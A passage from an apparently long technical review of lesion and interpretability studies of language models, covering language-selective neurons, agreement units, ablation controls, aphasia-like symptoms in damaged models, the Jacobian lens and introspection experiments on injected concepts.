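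Hanna and colleagues make this argument but do not test it, and its strength depends on how the search measures a difference. Suppose a neuron's average value is 2 for sentences and 1 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1. An outlier with the same pattern at 20 times the size would have averages of 40 and 20, with a standard deviation of 20. Ranking neurons by the raw difference would place the outlier far higher, while ranking them by the *t*-statistic, which divides the difference by a measure of the spread, would place the two equally. An outlier could still rank at the top under the *t*-statistic if its values hardly varied.

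Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, adapted AlKhamissi's method, including the *t*-statistic, and added a control to test whether outliers dominated the ranking. They took only acceptable sentences, randomly labelled half of them unacceptable, and ran the search on two separate halves of the data. If outliers dominated, both searches should have found the same units. The two sets overlapped by only 1.03%, about what random selection would give.

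The results of Han and colleagues are also hard to explain by outliers. Losing a critical neuron should ruin arithmetic as well as grammar, because a model that can't produce coherent text can't give the right number either. Yet setting the language neurons of Qwen2.5-32B to zero lowered scores on the other groups of tasks by only 0.7 points. A lesion study needs unrelated tasks as a comparison, because testing language alone can't rule out outliers as the explanation.

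### Why two searches disagreed about a language network

Hanna and colleagues found much less unity among language tasks than Han and colleagues did. To test whether a set of connections, or circuit, was enough for a task, they kept those connections as they were for the original sentence and gave all the others their values from the opposite sentence. If *m* is the intact model's performance, m_C the performance with only the circuit kept, and m_0 the performance on the opposite sentence, then

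faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

For verb agreement, performance is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose performance is 0.9 for the intact model, −0.9 for the opposite sentence and 0.63 with only the circuit kept. The circuit then recovers 1.53 of the 1.8 difference between the first two scores, so its faithfulness is 85%, the minimum that the researchers required.

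The median overlap was 15% between the circuits for two formal tasks and 11% between those for a formal and a functional task. If formal tasks relied on a single language network, the difference should have been much larger. Testing each circuit on other tasks gave a clearer separation. The circuit for one formal task recovered only a small share of the performance on another formal task, a median of 11%, but this was more than the 1% to 5% recovered when one task was formal and the other functional.

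The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different tasks and selected very different shares of the model. Hanna and colleagues had one formal test each of subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, negation, word meaning and invented plurals, while all three of Han and colleagues' formal tests covered determiners and nouns. When Hanna and colleagues searched for whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, their circuits included about a quarter of the model on average, and every circuit contained all the feed-forward layers. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons and found that the overlap within groups was 4.3 times the overlap across groups. When they selected 5%, the ratio fell to 1.4. Specialisation seems to be concentrated in a small number of neurons, and a search that includes many more will mostly find parts that serve all kinds of tasks.

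### Agreement units and the size of a lesion

Agreement appears to be a real category inside models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights on all 67 types of minimal pair in *BLiMP*. For each type, they picked the 1% of units (entries of the hidden state after each layer) that best distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences. When they split the sentences of one type into halves and searched each half separately, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%.

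Tests of determiner-noun agreement shared an average of 69% of their units with one another, and tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40%. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement and 6% to 8% between agreement and other rules. Tests of quantifiers shared few units even with each other, and no unit appeared in all 67 sets. These results are evidence against a general grammar component. If a model has lost subject-verb agreement, the developer should test other kinds of agreement next, because the same damage is most likely to have affected them.

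Some of this overlap may come from a general response to unexpected words and have little to do with grammar. The researchers also replaced nouns and verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with each other.

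The overlap extends to other languages when their grammar is similar. In Gemma 3, the units for Russian agreement overlapped with those for English by 10%, and the units for Chinese by 2%. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units for subject-verb agreement. A developer who finds damaged agreement in Czech has reason to check related languages too, although the researchers didn't test whether lesioning units found with one language harms another.

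To test whether the units matter, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on sentences they hadn't used for the search. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over all 67 types of pair, not only the agreement ones.

| Share of units set to zero | Units found by the search | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

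Removing the chosen 0.5% of units did more than five times as much harm as removing a random 0.5%. When the researchers removed 5%, most of the harm would have occurred with random units too. Without the random comparison, the larger lesion would look like stronger evidence that language depends on the chosen units.

Outliers may explain why random lesions become so harmful. Suppose a model has three massive entries in each of 30 layers, 90 in total. A random lesion of 0.5% of units would hit at least one of them 36% of the time, and a lesion of 5% would do so 99% of the time.

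The comparison also depends on the type of lesion. When the researchers replaced the values of 1% of units with an average instead of zero, scores fell by 7.88 points for chosen units and 5.82 for random ones. But they used a single average over all units and layers, not each unit's own average, so a replaced value could be far from anything the unit normally produces. In five of the seven models, this average was almost zero, and the two kinds of lesion had nearly the same effects.

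The losses also varied widely between models. Removing 1% of units lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points, but lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model by only 0.8. The rules with the most reproducible units did not show the greatest losses. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error even if the model doesn't depend on that unit, as with neuron B in the first table.

### When the ranking decides the result

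How neurons are ranked can change which language appears to have its own neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese than for English, or the reverse, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and measured how much the loss rose on 44 new sentences in each language. Because the test compares two languages, it does not separate language ability from reasoning.

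The researchers first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which is the same calculation as attribution patching with zero in place of the value from the opposite sentence. It therefore estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is how they then removed neurons. Removing neurons selective for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing neurons selective for English reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five.

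Whether Chinese appears to have neurons of its own while English appears to depend on shared ones varies with how the neurons are ranked. When the researchers ranked the neurons of nine models by how much more strongly they responded to one language than to the other, the effect was reliable in seven models for each language. Two of the Qwen models no longer showed it for Chinese.

When the researchers combined the results for both lesions, each lesion harmed its own language more than the other lesion did in all 17 models with the original ranking. This held even where the effect for one language was too small to establish alone. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for another, but a claim about how cleanly two languages separate needs support from more than one ranking.

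### Why a direction can matter when no neuron does

A small loss of ability after a lesion doesn't prove that the model can do without the information the lesioned neurons carry, because that information may be spread over so many neurons that each contributes almost nothing. Suppose 400 entries of a hidden state are each 0.1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. A later component can detect the plural by taking the dot product of these entries with a vector of length 1 whose 400 entries are all 0.05. The result is 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.

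Setting one of these entries to zero lowers the result from 2 to 1.995, which is unlikely to change any verb. The developer can instead remove the whole direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This subtracts 0.1 from each of the 400 entries and lowers the result to zero. The later component can then no longer distinguish plural from singular, although no single entry has changed much. A ranking of individual entries could therefore miss the mechanism completely. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their search.

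Wu and colleagues found a related difference when they tried to add a concept to a model's text. Fixing the value of the single neuron most selective for a concept made the output worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction, calculated as the average hidden state for sentences about Paris minus the average for neutral sentences, steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower and kept it fluent. This shows that a direction can introduce a concept that one neuron can't, but a separate lesion is needed to test whether the model would lose the concept without that direction.

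When a model has a backup, such as the second attention head for the plural in pythia-1b, a developer who removes one head at a time may see little change in the verb and wrongly conclude that neither head matters. Gradients don't reveal the backup either, because they describe the intact model, in which the second head is not yet compensating for the first. Removing both heads together would reveal the dependence. So would the method of Hanna and colleagues, which keeps only the chosen parts and corrupts the rest, so that a backup outside the chosen set can't compensate for a missing part.

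### Double dissociation and the question of modules

If a lesion harms grammar but not arithmetic, the reason may be that grammar is easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms grammar but spares arithmetic and another does the reverse. One ability being easier to disrupt can't explain both results. Han and colleagues found this pattern for language and formal reasoning, and they conclude that models develop separate modules much like those in the brain.

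A double dissociation doesn't require separate modules, though. Plaut and Shallice showed this in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) with a small network that learned to read 40 words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, and the concrete words had far more features of meaning. One set of connections led from letters to meanings, and "clean-up" units corrected meanings that were only partly right.

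Damage to the connections from letters to meanings impaired the network's reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more. Every word used both parts, but concrete words depended more on the clean-up units because their many features gave those units more information to use. Someone who saw only the reading errors might have wrongly inferred that the network had one module for concrete words and another for abstract ones.

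The same could be true of a language model. Grammar and arithmetic might use many of the same parts to different degrees, and a researcher who picks only the most specialised 0.1% of neurons would still find a double dissociation. The overlaps that Han and colleagues measured are compatible with this. With the top 0.1%, two tasks from the same group share about 23% of their neurons and two tasks from different groups about 6%. With the top 5%, the figures are about 25% and 19%. If the model consisted of cleanly separated modules, it would be hard to explain why the gap shrinks from about 17 percentage points to about 6.

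A model that has lost its grammar but can still do arithmetic has probably suffered damage to parts that grammar depends on more heavily than arithmetic does. These parts may also support other abilities, so the developer should test for those before changing or replacing the parts.

### Controls for a sound localisation

Several precautions follow from these disagreements, and most of them cost only extra runs:

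1. **Search and test on different sentences.** In one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the most selective neurons separated a concept from others by about six standard deviations on the sentences used to find them, and by only about two on new ones.
2. **Remove the same number of random neurons.** The random neurons should come from the same layers and have values of similar size, so that outliers are equally likely in both sets. One random draw isn't enough, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four.
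3. **Test unrelated abilities of similar difficulty.** The healthy models of Han and colleagues averaged between 81% and 85% in all four groups, so no group had much more room to fall than another.
4. **Vary the lesion and the ranking.** A result that appears only with zeros, at one lesion size or with one ranking may come from the method.
5. **Match the strength of changes to directions.** Wu and colleagues found that the same nominal change amounted to 12% of the hidden state's length in one model and 27% in another. They therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length.
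6. **Check that the parts are sufficient.** If the model can't do the task with only the chosen parts intact, the search has missed something.

All these tests examine the good version, so the developer still has to connect the results to the damage. The developer can run both versions on "The keys on the table" and copy the good version's values for the chosen neurons into the damaged model. If the damaged model then predicts "are" again, and copying values for the same number of randomly chosen neurons doesn't have that effect, the fault is in the chosen neurons or in something that feeds them. If the model still doesn't predict "are", the damage may be later in the model, or training may have changed how later layers use the same values.

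## What the errors reveal about the site of damage

Locating damaged components with lesions and patching takes many runs and a healthy version of the model. Faulty text is much easier to collect, so it would help if the kind of error showed which part had failed. Neurologists have made this kind of inference since the nineteenth century by studying the errors of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage.

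People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, but they understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Neurologists traditionally associate Broca's aphasia with damage to the left frontal lobe and Wernicke's with damage to the temporal lobe. These categories are rough, and two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms.

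*Lesioning an Attractor Network* (Hinton and Shallice, 1991) was an early attempt to reproduce patients' errors in a neural network. The damaged network made errors like those in deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read a word as another with a related meaning, such as "dog" for "cat". Researchers designed such networks to model particular disorders, so some resemblance was expected. Language models are a more independent test because they were not designed for this purpose.

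### The Text Aphasia Battery

Clinical tests assume that the patient can see pictures, hear questions and speak. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted one of them, the Quick Aphasia Battery, to written prompts and answers. Their version has four parts with five items each:

- **Connected text.** The model writes a few sentences on a subject such as a happy childhood memory.
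- **Word comprehension.** It picks one of six words, for example the animal with a mane.
- **Sentence comprehension.** It answers yes or no to questions such as "Are witnesses questioned by police?"
- **Repetition.** It copies words and sentences exactly, starting with "house".

Simple software can score the last three parts. For connected text, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each of 19 symptoms as present or absent. The symptoms include invented words, missing function words, unclear meaning and perseveration (repeating a word or phrase).

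To test the scorer, five speech-language pathologists marked 561 texts, of which 306 came from people with aphasia and 255 from lesioned models. Two or three of the experts marked the same 82 texts, and the researchers measured agreement on these with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.286 among the experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority view, so Gemini is almost as reliable as an expert. But experts often disagree about what is wrong with a text. If two raters each found a symptom in 20% of texts, they would agree on 68% of texts by chance and on only 77% with a kappa of 0.286.

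### Attention and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues then used the battery to test whether damage to different matrices causes different symptoms. They took five versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, each with about a billion weights, and lesioned 25% to 100% of one matrix in one layer at a time. The lesioned models answered 20 prompts, which gave 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 without repeats. This time the scorer looked for 21 symptoms.

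At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after a lesion to a feed-forward matrix (gate, up or down) and in 56.8% after a lesion to an attention matrix (query, key, value or output). To see whether the types of symptom also differed, the researchers compared lesions of the same severity in the same layer of the same model. The table gives the six largest differences, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the symptom was more common after feed-forward lesions.

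| Symptom | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 |
| Off topic | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 |
| Stereotyped phrases | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 |
| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 |
| Perseveration | 0.86 | −0.39 to 2.08 |
| Short, simplified sentences | 0.79 | 0.16 to 1.43 |

Roll and colleagues conclude that feed-forward lesions make text vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift from the prompt, while attention lesions mainly cause problems with fluency and phonology. The table supports the claim about vagueness best. After a correction for testing 21 symptoms, only the differences in unclear meaning and false starts remain statistically significant. False starts are a fluency symptom but were more common after feed-forward lesions, which is evidence against the claim about attention.

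The researchers combine all the differences into a single distance between the two symptom profiles:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²)

Each *d* is the difference for one symptom. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. Unclear meaning alone accounts for more than half of the squared distance (2.72², or 7.4, of about 13.9). Chance would always produce some distance, so the researchers repeatedly swapped the two kinds of lesion at random within the matched pairs. A distance this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

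The difference is therefore real for these models and prompts, but small. Raising the severity of a lesion by one step typically changed the profile by about as much (3.68 points). Removing a whole matrix made the difference clearer, at 8.05 points. When the researchers trained a classifier on some models and used it to identify the kind of lesion in another, its balanced accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 50% for chance. Each profile already averaged the answers to 20 prompts, so a developer who collects a similar number of bad answers can't expect to do much better.

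Which symptoms differ between key lesions and feed-forward lesions is also uncertain. Judgements by a second scorer, Gemma 4, matched Gemini's 93.6% of the time in a sample of 300 outputs. Gemma's scores also showed different profiles for the two kinds of lesion, but they differed from Gemini's on which symptoms were more common after which lesion. Agreement between a Qwen scorer and Gemini was barely above chance. Simple counts that need no scorer, such as the share of unique words, did separate the two kinds of lesion, so Gemini's scoring is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

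Intact models also have many of the same symptoms. In connected text, repetition, stereotyped phrasing and drift had an average rate of 33.4% in lesioned models and 32.3% in intact ones. Semantic symptoms were about equally common, at 4.3% and 4.4%. The decoding setting is partly responsible, because always choosing the most probable token encourages loops. In Gemma, sampling with a penalty on repeated words eliminated the loops even after gate lesions. A repeated sentence is therefore evidence of damage only if the intact model doesn't also repeat itself.

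### Depth, training and model size

Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing function words, missing word endings and simplified sentences were most common when the researchers damaged the first layers. Unclear meaning and invented words were most common after damage in the first half of the model. False starts and phonological symptoms were most common after damage about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising, since people often think of meaning as a late stage of processing. They suggest that the later layers may mainly produce the words.

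The researchers scaled every symptom to its own range, so this pattern shows where each symptom peaks but not how common it is there. Over all lesions, the average phonological symptom appeared in 0.2% of outputs and the average fluency symptom in 1.4%, so the late peaks depend on few examples. Lesions in the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on the symptoms, which is a more useful finding for diagnosis. However, Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in the last few layers of many models, so a developer can't rule those layers out.

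The same lesion can also cause far fewer symptoms in one model than in another. Instruction-tuned versions had 81% fewer symptoms than base versions, although the proportions of the symptoms were similar. Someone who judged the damage to an instruction-tuned model by results from a base model would greatly underestimate it.

In Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms returned only when the researchers damaged several layers together. Removing a quarter of the gate weights caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, while removing a quarter of the key weights caused them in 2%. Larger models may have more redundancy, but single-layer damage can't be harmless at every site in every model of this size, because removing one weight from an early down matrix in Llama-7B ruined the text.

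The location of damage can matter more than the number of weights it affects. When Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma, a total of 3.8 million weights, the average answer became 89% shorter. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from those layers left the length unchanged.

### Do lesioned models have Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia?

Other researchers report closer matches between particular lesions and particular types of aphasia. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. They replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers and measured the effect on tests of syntax and sentence meaning. They then damaged more and more of the experts that syntax or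 meaning depended on.

Researchers gave the damaged models questions from clinical interviews and compared the answers with 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and 63 from people with Wernicke's. They report that damage to the syntax experts produced text like that of Broca's aphasia, and damage to the meaning experts produced text like that of Wernicke's. The Broca-like deficits required widespread damage, while damage to fewer experts produced the Wernicke-like ones. Damaging experts chosen for their role in syntax unsurprisingly harmed syntax, so the comparison with patients is the more important evidence.

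Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, also found Broca's aphasia harder to imitate. They lesioned a Chinese model that describes pictures and compared its descriptions of one drawing with those of 51 patients. Lesions to single layers or attention heads made its text most similar to that of Wernicke's patients, but the margins were small. Average BLEU-1 scores, which measure word overlap, were 0.09 for Wernicke's, 0.08 for global aphasia (the most severe type) and 0.06 for Broca's.

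The researchers also damaged the most influential 1% of weights in each of the model's 224 matrices. They link 16 matrices to Broca's aphasia, five to Wernicke's and three to global aphasia, and take the larger number as a sign that Broca's is harder to reproduce. That follows only if all 16 had to be damaged together. If damaging any one of them was enough, the larger number would suggest that Broca's is easier to reproduce. The description doesn't make clear which was the case. A match with a category of aphasia can also mean little. The lesioned model matched to global aphasia produced random symbols such as "t-000}", which no patient would say.

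In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They fine-tuned copies of each on speech from patients with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the components by how involved they were in this training. They then damaged the top-ranked components in the original models, up to a few percent of the total. They measured severity with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, whose overall score runs from 0 to 100. A person who scores below 93.8 counts as having aphasia.

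Damage to the chosen components lowered the scores more systematically than damage to the same number of random ones. This shows that the components matter for language but is weaker evidence for specific types of aphasia. The overall score measures severity, so two models that both score 60 could make entirely different errors. The ranking of components is also indirect because, like attribution patching, it uses gradients to estimate how much removing a weight would change the model's prediction of patients' speech. A highly ranked component may help the model imitate Broca's aphasia, so removing it could make the imitation worse.

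Roll and colleagues agree that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but they argue that matching categories hides large differences in symptoms. They used the same battery to score 5,000 transcripts from people with aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. The table gives the share of texts with each symptom.

| Symptom | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
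| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Speech with little content | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Perseveration | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In the texts that experts had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did.

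One study compared the symptom profiles of lesioned models and human speakers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles with identical shapes. The best match for Broca's aphasia was gate lesions, at 0.67, but healthy speakers matched key lesions even better, at 0.70. Only the match between key lesions and anomic aphasia, at 0.81, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, yet the main symptom of anomic aphasia, difficulty finding words, almost never occurred in the lesioned models.

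The reply is a convincing warning about categories, but it doesn't refute the other studies. Transcribed speech and generated text differ for reasons unrelated to damage, and the decoding setting inflated the models' repetition. Roll and colleagues also damaged one matrix at a time, whereas both studies of OLMoE selected components across the model for their role in language. Such targeted damage might resemble aphasia more closely, but testing this would require scoring the damaged OLMoE models on each symptom with the same battery.

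### Working backwards from the errors

Picture naming allows a more direct test of whether errors reveal the site of damage. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of single layers in LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-weight model that can describe images. They sorted its answers into seven types, such as correct, related in meaning ("dog" for "cat") or similar in sound ("mat" for "cat"). For 97.8% of 278 stroke survivors, they found a noise setting at which the model's rates matched the person's for at least six of the seven types.

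A model can match a patient's error rates while failing on different pictures, and searching through 4,000 settings makes close matches easier to find. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the same pictures were difficult for both. For six of eight types of answer, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50, which corresponds to 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures. The exceptions were words that sound like the right one and invented words unlike it. The researchers had predicted these exceptions because the model selects tokens and never assembles speech sounds. A misspelled word in generated text is therefore poor evidence of damage to anything like a patient's sound system.

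In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA in 4,840 ways and trained a second network to infer the damage from the answers. The second network received 166 measurements for each damaged model, including error rates, answer lengths and token probabilities. It identified the exact layer 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers 77.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for guessing. It was most accurate for damage to the first three layers, where it identified the exact layer 36.1% of the time, compared with about 12% for most of the middle layers.

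The network estimated the extent of the damage better, explaining 57% of the variation in the share of units affected. To check its inferences, the researchers applied the inferred damage to a fresh copy of LLaVA, which closely reproduced the original errors in 81.4% of cases. Identifying the exact layer made no detectable difference to this rate. In a separate run, the rate was 79.9%, and it fell to 62.8% when the researchers replaced the inferred layer with a random one and to 42.4% when they replaced the inferred strength with an average. Damage in different layers can therefore cause nearly the same errors, so a lesion that reproduces a model's errors isn't necessarily the one the model has.

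These results are probably better than a developer could achieve in practice. The network had thousands of examples from the same model, and every example had the same kind of damage in a single layer. Producing one such set took about 2,400 hours of GPU time.

### Diagnosing one answer

Suppose a Gemma 3 model is asked to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl, and it writes "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. This answer is one of Roll and colleagues' examples, so the lesion is known. The developer first gives the healthy version the same prompt with the same settings. It describes the scene without looping, so the loop is evidence that something has changed, although the developer should confirm this with more prompts.

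The next question is whether the damage is in attention or in a feed-forward layer. Perseveration was 0.86 points more common after feed-forward lesions, and its average rate was 43.4%, which implies rates of roughly 43.9% and 43.0%. If both kinds of damage were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a feed-forward lesion is now

43.9 / (43.9 + 43.0) ≈ 50.5%

The symptom is therefore almost no help in locating the damage. A developer who followed the general rule that feed-forward damage causes repetition would also look in the wrong place, because the researchers had removed the attention key matrix in layer 12. The evidence on depth is a little more useful. Late lesions rarely caused symptoms, so the damage is more likely to be in the first 18 of the model's 26 layers, but that is still most of the model.

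Another lesioned copy of the same model answered the prompt with vague sentences such as "She has a thing." The same calculation for unclear meaning gives a 55% probability of feed-forward damage. Guessing feed-forward damage would be correct here, because the lesion was in the up matrix of layer 8, but a guess with those odds would often be wrong. Twenty vague answers wouldn't make the inference much more reliable, because answers from the same damaged model aren't independent evidence.

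A third copy wrote only the word "the", over and over. For this copy, an early feed-forward layer is a more reasonable first guess, because gate lesions often had this effect and removing the super weight from an early down matrix of Llama-7B also made "the" much more probable. The guess would be right, since the researchers had removed the gate matrix in layer 0. But nobody has measured how often other damage produces the same text, so the developer can't calculate the probability that the guess is right.

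Guesses about the site of damage based on a network's errors are useful only for deciding where to look first. If the developer suspects a copying error or faulty compression and has a healthy copy of the network, comparing the weights matrix by matrix will locate the damage far more reliably than reading the answers. Further training changes nearly all the weights, so in that case copying activations from the healthy version into the damaged one is the better test.

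## What a model with damaged language can still communicate

Users need to know how far they can rely on a model's answers, even when its errors don't reveal where the damage is. A model can communicate a fact only if its hidden states represent the fact, the fact affects the words the model writes, and a reader can recover the fact from those words. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses the message "2 elephants and 1 lion" to illustrate how this can go wrong. The table combines two of the paper's illustrations, the second and the fourth, with two invented ones.

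| Case | What the model writes | Does the content reach the words? | Who can recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | "two elephant and one lion is there" | Yes | Most readers |
| Fluent text, lost content | "democracy is a political system" | No | Nobody |
| Wrong language | "zwei Elefanten und ein Löwe" | Yes | Anyone who reads German |
| Private code | "floopy globber" | Yes | Only a network that has learned the code |

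In the first case, the grammar is wrong but the animals and their numbers are right. Similarly, Qwen2.5-32B still reasoned correctly after researchers lesioned its language neurons. But broken grammar can also remove content. If a model loses English word order and writes "elephant lion chased", the reader can't tell which animal chased the other.

Fluent text without the content is more dangerous because readers get no sign that anything is missing. It would pass a grammar test and could have a low perplexity. To detect the loss, a developer can give the descriptions to someone who hasn't seen the pictures and ask how many elephants each picture shows. Suppose each question has four options, and readers of the healthy model's descriptions get 95 of 100 questions right, while readers of the damaged model's get 30. Guessing would get about 25 right, so the damaged model's descriptions conveyed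 almost none of the content. If the damaged model answers 90 of the questions correctly when asked directly, it still has the information but leaves it out of its descriptions.

A translator can completely repair the third case, in which the model uses the wrong language. Sometimes only one word is affected. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, quote a model that wrote about the ratio of "相似 triangles" in an English sentence. The Chinese word means "similar", so the geometry is right.

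A reader can't tell a private code from nonsense by looking at it. The developer has to test whether the network that wrote the text, or another network, can do something with the text that it couldn't do without it.

### How information reaches the words

A probe can show that the hidden states contain a piece of information, but not that the model can put it into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this second step in healthy Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each number of one vector when a number in another vector rises slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculated how the hidden state *h* affects the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The lens replaces all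 the later layers with this average matrix J and then applies the usual readout:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result ranks the words that *h* tends to make the model write, now or later. In a single prompt, a hidden state might favour "Paris" only because the prompt asks for a capital. Averaging over many prompts removes most of these special cases.

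The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state, which researchers can use in experiments. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and swapped the hidden state's values along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, leaving everything else the same. For example, values of 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby" would become 1 and 5. This time the model answered "Rugby".

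The researchers built the lens from effects on the output, so some connection between the lens and the answer is inevitable. They therefore also tested concept vectors obtained without it, by averaging hidden states. They split each vector into a verbalisable part, which a few lens directions could account for, and a remainder. The verbalisable part made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when the researchers scaled both changes to the same size, swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped later layers from converting the remainder into the verbalisable format.

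A model can therefore hold a great deal of information about something, and use it in its writing, without being able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
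| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does a passage with an inserted French sentence switch languages? | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages. So a damaged model calling its own Spanish text French doesn't show that its Spanish is damaged, and a model's claim that it can't write Czech isn't good evidence that it has lost that ability.

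A model can also lose content while its language stays fluent. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to write. When the range was widest, Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer any questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its summaries and translations became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it still continued ordinary text fluently, with plausible but generic words, and correctly judged whether sentences were acceptable English, so a grammar test would not have detected the damage.

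Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that the model can then rely on the written steps instead of holding intermediate results in its hidden states. A developer who finds fluent but empty answers should therefore ask for intermediate steps before concluding that the content is gone.

The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. When the researchers exchanged concepts such as countries, months and numbers in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

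None of these experiments used a model with accidental damage, but a developer could apply the lens to one. They would need to calculate J separately for the undamaged and damaged versions. If the lens shows "Paris" in the middle layers of both versions but only the undamaged one writes it, the fault is probably in the later layers or in token selection. If the lens doesn't show "Paris" in the damaged version, the knowledge may still be in the part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't cover.

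### Can a model report its own damage?

Developers could save a lot of work if they could ask a model whether something was wrong with it. The closest evidence on whether this is possible comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately disturb a model's hidden states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) first recorded a vector for a concept, for instance by taking the hidden state for a prompt in capital letters and subtracting the hidden state for the same kind of prompt in ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector in some trials but not others, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

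Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The production models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. After the capital-letters injection, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written any text that could have revealed the concept.

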